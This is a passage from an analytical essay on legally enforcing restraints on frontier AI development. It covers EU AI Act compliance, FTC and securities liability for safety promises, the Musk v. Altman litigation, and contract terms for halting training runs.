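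Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory must write a safety framework and define in advance which risks it will accept. It agrees to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under those criteria. This limit on development may mean that OpenAI still has a duty to stop in Europe, even though its Frontier Governance Framework omits the rule about Critical capability.

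The company sets its own criteria, so the limit starts out only as strict as the company makes it. But the company can't loosen those criteria as freely as it can under SB 53. It has to explain any change to the Commission's AI Office, and the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the framework says. A company that leaves the code still has to prove by other means that it complies with the Act.

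The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic took in $17 billion in each quarter of a year, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. Its power is weaker over a model that the company never sells in Europe. A developer that keeps AGI in a Californian data centre for its own research could argue that the Act doesn't apply.

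### Deceiving customers or investors

A company can also be liable for a promise that misled people, even if the promise was not binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The statement generally has to be misleading when the company makes it, so a company is usually not liable for a promise it made sincerely and later withdrew.

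A customer could argue that the headline of Anthropic's old policy promised a pause while a footnote took much of the promise back. The FTC looks at the overall impression a statement creates, and fine print does not normally correct a misleading headline. GovAI writes that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic would reply that the full text was public and that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of its developer's policy on training runs. A business that paid more for a cautious supplier would be a better witness than an ordinary subscriber.

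Retroactive changes are riskier for a company. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading products for children. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held. An AI company would come closest to this if it used a safety promise to sell a long contract, then withdrew the promise before the contract ended.

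CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands are not accusations, and it isn't clear whether the agency is interested in the abandoned pause. But the demands give the agency access to internal emails, which could show whether a company believed its own promise.

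The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it seeks an order instead. A company that breaks the order can be fined about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. An order could require a company to follow its published safety policy, and the company could not then change that requirement on its own.

Investors can claim much more. American securities law lets them recover losses if a company misled them about something important. If the false statement was in an offering document, they don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its offering. If a false statement in the prospectus made the shares fall 10 per cent below the offer price, the buyers' losses could reach $8.1 billion.

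Vague promises are a poor basis for a lawsuit by investors. In a 2017 case, investors sued Hewlett-Packard because its chief executive had broken the ethics code that the company promoted. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim because the code stated aspirations, not facts. A court would probably treat "We strive to develop AI safely" the same way. "We will not train this model until an outside auditor approves our security" is much closer to a statement of fact, especially if the company has no auditor.

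Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nine months before it sold shares, which reduced the risk of investor lawsuits over it. With the commitment still in force, investors could have sued if the company had never meant to keep it or had not warned them what keeping it would cost.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can the company lower its own standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
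| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher | Yes, but not below the Act's own duties |
| Consumer-protection law | The FTC, and states under their own laws | About $53,000 per breach of an FTC order | Usually, for the future |
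| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Fines, plus investors' losses | Yes, if it doesn't mislead investors |

### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress could override the state laws by passing a federal one. It considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

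The developers want a say in any replacement. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Mowshowitz judged that it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted.

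As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed such a bill, and no court appears to have struck down SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A drafter who relies on either law should still repeat the promise in a contract or charter, because a federal statute that cancelled the state-law duty to follow a framework would leave only the company's voluntary promise.

Federal officials have also stopped the use of AI models without relying on a company's promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models. Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours. The order worked quickly, but it applied only to existing models and left Anthropic free to train new ones.

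### Do legal duties lead companies to promise less?

A company has a reason to promise less if it can be held to its promises. Both leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, now have one document for regulators and a more ambitious one for the public. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first to do this, and that its Frontier Compliance Framework contains no binding rules on models it uses internally. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed the same pattern. Anthropic states in its scaling policy that it will deal with legal requirements "through separate documents".

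The evidence that the law caused these changes is mixed. OpenAI's narrower framework appeared soon after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, but also shortly before the European Commission gained its power to fine, and a company might want one text that satisfies both regulators. Competition and the cost of the higher safeguards explain Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause better than SB 53 does, because the company was already meeting its legal duties through its separate framework.

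The fines are also too small to be the main reason. If a company saw a 20 per cent chance of having to break a promise, the expected fine under SB 53 would be at most $200,000 per violation. Its lawyers are more likely to worry about investigators reading internal emails, or about investors using an admitted violation in a much larger lawsuit.

A narrow promise that a state can enforce may still be worth more than a broad one that nobody can. Anthropic's original pause commitment was broad, but nobody could enforce it, and the company dropped it as soon as it thought keeping it was unrealistic. But companies can currently gain a reputation from broad promises while being legally responsible only for narrow ones.

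Legislators could close that gap by making every published safety commitment enforceable, but some companies would then publish as little as possible. The better remedy is a legal minimum that applies whatever a company publishes. New York's original bill set a minimum for releasing models, and the EU has one for managing risk. A minimum for development could require any company above a compute threshold to stop a training run when named tests show a specified danger, and to get a regulator's consent before resuming. Companies would then gain nothing by promising less than the law required, and could still commit to stricter limits.

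## Going to court: who can sue, by when, and what a judge can order

Until the law sets minimum standards for AI development, enforcing a restraint usually requires a lawsuit. The fullest record of what such a lawsuit involves is *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund, and lost because he sued too late. He did not ask for a halt to AGI development, but he faced the same obstacles as a rights holder seeking one. He needed evidence of a breach, standing (the legal right to bring the claim), proof of a promise, and an order that would still make a difference.

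### From a "Founding Agreement" to a verdict about dates

Musk first sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in February 2024, mainly claiming that it had broken a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI as a nonprofit and share the technology openly. No signed document of that name existed, so his lawyers pieced the agreement together from early emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. He withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August.

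Musk then asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company while the case was pending. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal district court for Northern California, refused. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she noted that Musk had emails but no contract or gift document, and she called his chance of proving his claim a "toss-up". She offered him an early trial on the conversion because the full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

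That trial began on 27 April 2026 and covered three claims. Musk alleged that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by accepting his money for a specific charitable purpose and using it for another. He also alleged that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself at his expense, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust.

Accounts of how much he gave differ. Fortune (2025) put the sum at around $45 million, and the judge's first ruling put it at more than $44 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, from January 2026, gives approximately $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent. The order is the better source because both sides had exchanged evidence by then.

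The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. On 18 May, it took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she dismissed the claims the same day. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

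Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. Reports conflict on the claim against Microsoft. Law360 reports that the jurors never reached it, whereas the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they found it was also filed too late. Either way, they made no finding about what Microsoft knew or did. The judge, who had kept AI's risks largely out of the trial, said a federal court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

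Musk announced that he would appeal. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks such findings can rarely be appealed because the deadline is usually a clear rule. Musk's best argument would probably concern when the filing period began, which is less clear. Federal appeals also normally wait until the trial court has resolved every claim, and Musk's antitrust claims are still pending, so his lawyer planned to ask for permission to appeal early. By early December there was no public sign that an appeals court had taken up the case.

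### How a holder could learn of a breach

A press report may alert a holder to a breach, but it is weak evidence in court. Musk's company xAI joined his request for an injunction and alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors. Its evidence was three news articles, which the judge gave little weight because they were hearsay. xAI admitted that it could not produce a statement from any investor, and Altman denied the allegation in a sworn declaration. If OpenAI had learned from a newspaper that Microsoft was training a forbidden model, it would have started with similarly weak evidence.

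A right to audit is the most direct solution. An auditor could compare the company's training plans with its logs, its chip records and the saved copies of each model. The contract would have to cover affiliates and outside suppliers, or the company could move a training run to a data centre that the auditor can't enter.

Cloud records are harder for a restrained company to alter because another company keeps them. They show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but may not show whether those chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. They would also have been little help against Microsoft, which owns its data centres. In England, a court can order a third party mixed up in wrongdoing to disclose what it knows, under a rule from *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974). A holder might use that rule to obtain a cloud supplier's records before suing.

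Employees know what a training run is for, but most have promised to keep their work secret. Federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A breach of a private contract may not count as a violation of law, and the protection doesn't cover an engineer who tells a competitor. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation, but only when they report serious dangers or violations of that statute. The contract should therefore allow staff to speak to the auditor and forbid the company to punish them for it.

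Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand the other's documents, a process called discovery. Musk obtained private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had written in 2017. In one, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if the company converted three months later, "then it was a lie". An auditor of training runs would never have found these notes. Musk got them only after he sued, roughly seven years after Brockman wrote them, so discovery is much too slow for catching a breach, though it is good for proving one.

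### Who has standing

OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject Musk's trust claim without a trial, arguing that he had no standing to sue and that there was no trust to enforce. Until 1964, only the Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" to sue, and later courts extended this to donors. In 2005, for example, a court allowed a donor that had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to sue when the university failed to appoint somebody qualified.

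OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had donated through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge held that Musk still had standing, since the funds had sent the money where he advised. She reasoned that ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

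A donor can therefore enforce a restriction on a nonprofit AI laboratory, at least in California. But a gift for the laboratory's general purposes does not create a trust, so the donor should put the condition in writing before paying. A written condition such as "for AI research that involves no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" would be far easier to enforce than one inferred from an exchange of emails.

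| Claimant | What they could enforce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The other party to a contract | The contract | It may prefer to sell a waiver |
| A donor | A specific condition on a gift to a charity | A general gift creates no trust |
| A stockholder | The company's charter and its directors' duties | Directors have wide discretion, and some suits require a minimum holding |
| An attorney general | Charity law, undertakings and state statutes | Competing priorities and political pressure |
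| An employee | Their own contract and their protection from retaliation | Promises that the company made to others |
| A member of the public | Usually nothing until the company harms them | No contract and no injury of their own |

Some laws specify who can sue. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, also accused OpenAI's directors of self-dealing. The relevant California statute lets the Attorney General, or the nonprofit's current members, directors and officers, bring such a claim. Musk and Zilis had left OpenAI, so the judge dismissed theirs. The statute also lets the Attorney General authorise a private person to sue, as a "relator". They had applied for this status, but the Attorney General had not responded by March 2025. An advocacy group that wanted to enforce a nonprofit's promises could also apply, but the Attorney General would have to agree.

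### Why the public can rarely enforce someone else's contract

A contract can give rights to a person who did not sign it, known as a third-party beneficiary. Under *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a California court asks whether the outsider would benefit, whether the parties were motivated to provide that benefit, and whether a lawsuit by the outsider would fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. In that case, an employee sued the company that ran her employer's payroll, claiming it had miscalculated her wages. She lost because her employer's main reason for hiring the payroll company was its own convenience.

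The public would have had a similar problem enforcing Microsoft's promise not to develop AGI. Even if the promise made everyone safer, OpenAI presumably wanted it for protection against a competitor, and neither company likely expected everyone in the world to be able to sue over it.

Even when a company's agreement with a government is meant to help the public, as many are, members of the public may be unable to enforce it. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles, and then allegedly failed to do so. The California Supreme Court did not let the residents sue. The contracts already set out what the government could recover, and the court saw no intention to give each resident a claim as well. A court would probably not let a Californian sue to enforce OpenAI's promises to the state's Attorney General either.

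A drafter can avoid the problem by naming who may enforce the restriction. In the United States, "The Safety Foundation may enforce clause 4 in its own name" would generally be enough. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 also lets a third party enforce a term if the contract says it may. The companies could still delete the clause later, but under the Restatement of Contracts they generally lose that power once the foundation has agreed to the promise at their request, relied on it or sued. It is therefore safer for the foundation to countersign the contract when the companies sign it.

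People without a contractual right must show that the company has harmed them or is about to. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court allowed damages only for those whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses. The rest had faced a risk that never materialised. Someone who seeks an injunction can rely on a future harm, but it must be imminent and substantial. A federal judge could find that a small increase in everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, even if extremely important, is too speculative and too widely shared for any one person to sue over.

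### Suing in time

Musk filed his case against OpenAI on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft on 14 November. Each claim had a time limit, counted back from the relevant filing. The American Bazaar reports the cut-off dates: 5 August 2021 for the trust claim (three years), 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment (two years) and 14 November 2021 for aiding and abetting (three years). A claim was too late if the harm arose before its cut-off date, unless Musk neither knew nor should have known about the harm.

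The documents made it hard to believe Musk's claim that he recognised the breach only when Microsoft invested $10 billion. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him how much it had moved out of the nonprofit. The judge thought the dispute close enough for a jury, which sided with OpenAI.

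OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and accused Musk of holding back his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Both descriptions have some merit. Deadlines stop people from delaying a claim until it is most damaging, but this one also left the main question unanswered after a three-week trial.

A holder that receives regular reports has a particular reason to act quickly, because each report that reveals a breach can also start the clock. The time available depends on the governing law:

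- California allows four years for a written contract and two for an unwritten one.
- Delaware normally allows three, but the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 can agree on up to 20.
- England allows six, or 12 if the parties sign the contract as a deed.

The parties can also sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitation period while they negotiate. The contract can also treat every forbidden training run as a separate breach. In *Aryeh v. Canon* (2013), a customer complained that Canon had repeatedly overcharged him on a copier lease. The California Supreme Court held that each charge started its own limitation period, so he could still sue over the recent ones. With such a contract term, a holder that overlooked a breach in 2026 could still sue over another in 2030.

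Anyone who wants an injunction has much less time than these periods allow, because a judge may treat even a few months' delay as a sign that the matter is not urgent.

### Proving the promise

Musk's legal theory changed during the case, mainly because he had so little in writing. In October 2025 the judge made him choose between his implied contract and unjust enrichment claims, and he chose unjust enrichment. That also ended his claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract, because he was no longer asserting one.

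Musk's emails with his co-founders contained something close to a promise. In September 2017 he told them that he would stop funding OpenAI without "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" A lawyer for Musk could call that acceptance. OpenAI's lawyer would answer that Altman was only describing his state of mind and did not say how long he would remain enthusiastic. OpenAI also had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

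The judge came closer to granting the injunction than the result suggests. She accepted that using the public's money to fund a conversion would cause irreparable harm, and that if a trust existed, fairness and the public interest would favour Musk. She denied the injunction because his proof of the trust was not strong enough, and a signed document setting out the trust might have changed the outcome.

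Written notice also helps in suing outsiders. To hold Microsoft liable, Musk had to show that it actually knew of the breach. His best evidence was a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, doubted that OpenAI's big donors had meant to fund a closed, for-profit venture. The judge thought that this and other documents justified a trial on that question. But OpenAI had assured Microsoft in their contracts that the deal would break no obligation to anyone else. A holder can guard against that defence by sending a copy of the restraint to the company's main investors and cloud suppliers, which would make it hard for them to claim later that they didn't know about it.

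### Damages and agreed sums

The usual remedy for a broken contract is enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other had kept its promise. Suppose B breaks a ban and launches a powerful model a year early, and A's revenue falls by $2 billion. A can claim only the part of that loss that B caused, minus the costs A saved by serving fewer customers. If half of the lost revenue would have gone to a third company anyway, B caused only $1 billion of the loss. The long-term value of being first is harder still to prove. If A is a charity that wanted the ban for safety, it may have lost nothing that a court can measure.

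A might instead ask for the price B would have had to pay for a waiver. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court rejected that approach for an ordinary promise not to compete. A woman had sold her share of a care business and secretly set up a rival. The buyer had to prove its actual loss, however difficult that was.

Claims for unjust enrichment are based instead on the defendant's gain and can be enormous. Musk's expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. The expert was still testifying when the jury returned its verdict, so nobody ruled on his method.

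The parties can avoid these arguments by agreeing on a sum in advance. In California the sum is valid unless the company that broke the promise shows that the amount was unreasonable when the parties signed. It has to bear some relation to the harm they could foresee at the time. But when breaches are hard to detect, only a very large penalty will deter them. If A would foreseeably lose only $5 billion, a judge would probably strike down a $40 billion penalty as too large, even if it had to be that large to deter a breach.

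English law is more flexible, because the test is whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), an advertising executive had sold most of his business and then broken his promise not to compete. Under the contract, his breach cancelled later instalments of the price, worth up to about $44 million. The UK Supreme Court upheld the clause, treating it as part of the price rather than a punishment. An AI contract could copy that structure. A would release each payment, or each new model, only after an auditor certified that B had complied, instead of fining B for a breach.

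### Orders to stop

Courts have long enforced promises not to do something. In November 1851 the opera singer Johanna Wagner agreed to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre for three months, then accepted a better offer from a competing theatre. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the Lord Chancellor would not force her to sing for Lumley, but he forbade her to sing for anyone else. It was easy to tell whether she had obeyed. A court can enforce a ban on training runs above a stated size in the same way, but enforcing a promise to "develop AGI responsibly" would require a judge to supervise the laboratory's work.

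In US federal courts an injunction is never automatic. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts now apply widely, the claimant must show that:

- it has suffered irreparable harm
- money would not be an adequate remedy
- the balance of hardship between the parties favours an order
- an order would not harm the public interest.

To get a preliminary injunction, the claimant must also show that it is likely to win, or at least that its case raises serious questions and the balance of hardship is strongly in its favour.

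Losing a lead in AI does not automatically count as irreparable harm. xAI quoted Microsoft's chief executive as saying that OpenAI had enjoyed a "two-year lead", but the judge held that this was not enough by itself, particularly since xAI had raised more than $11 billion. She also remarked that Musk's offer to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion undermined his claim of irreparable harm. A holder that has been negotiating the price of a waiver should expect a similar response, because it has suggested that money would be adequate compensation.

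The public interest could favour either side. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the US Navy's use of sonar, although the sonar might injure whales, because the Navy needed realistic training. An AI developer would surely argue that stopping its work would help China. The holder would reply that a short stop would do the country little harm and might prevent a very harmful accident.

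A claimant usually has to provide security in case the court later decides that it should not have stopped the defendant. Suppose an order idles 100,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each:

100,000 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $216 million for 30 days

A large company could provide that security, but few charities could. The contract should cap the security, although a judge may not feel bound by it. The contract should also state that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware's Court of Chancery often accepts such a statement as sufficient proof of that harm, while federal judges tend to treat it as one piece of evidence.

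Timing matters most because a court can't undo training. It can order a company to delete a model, as the Federal Trade Commission required in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures. But the company's engineers would still remember what worked, and no order can take back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

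### Twenty-one months in court and eight months of AI progress

Musk's federal case took just over 21 months from filing to verdict, even though the judge expedited it. When the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test was released in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to figures quoted by Mowshowitz. One test is a narrow measure of progress, but even the lower score is a huge change in eight months, less than half the time the case took.

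| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| *Musk v. Altman*, from federal filing to verdict | 21 months |
| *Epic v. Apple*, from preliminary injunction to trial | Under 8 months |
| AI's rise from under 1 to 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | 8 months |
| Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, from filing to refusal | 3 months |
| *Twitter v. Musk*, from filing to the scheduled trial | 3 months |
| Emergency arbitration under International Chamber of Commerce rules | About 15 days |
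| GPT-6 Astra, from the restart of OpenAI's largest training run to launch | 6 days |

The same judge handled *Epic v. Apple*, a dispute over Apple's app store. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* reports that this was the last case in which she had granted a preliminary injunction, and that she granted it only in part. Delaware courts can be faster. When Twitter sued there in July 2022 to make Musk complete his purchase of the company, the trial was set for October, though he bought the company before then. But a developer could still finish a training run and release the model within three months.

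A final judgment is therefore likely to come too late, so the first few days of the case matter most. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order almost immediately, and if she does so without hearing the other side, it normally lasts up to 14 days. She would have very little evidence, however. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that she does not grant injunctions "unless I know what the endgame is". A holder can answer that concern much better by asking for a two-week stop while an expert tests one model than by asking her to stop AGI.

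The surest way to gain time is to agree beforehand on how a training run can be stopped. Suppose the contract lets the holder halt a run once an auditor certifies that it has passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The company must then save the model's current state and pause within 24 hours. If it doesn't, its cloud supplier, which has also signed, must suspend its access to the chips. An emergency arbitrator then has 14 days to decide whether the run can resume. If the company ignores the halt, the holder can ask a judge to enforce a specific, temporary duty that the company accepted in writing, and the judge can do so without deciding what AGI is.

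The company would want protection from a competitor that called halts just to slow it down. At the same chip prices, a 14-day pause would waste about $101 million of computing. The contract could limit the holder to two halts a year and make it pay that cost whenever the arbitrator found the auditor was wrong. After an unjustified halt, the company could restart from its saved work, having lost money and two weeks. If the holder had to wait for a trial instead, a justified complaint might succeed only after the model was finished.
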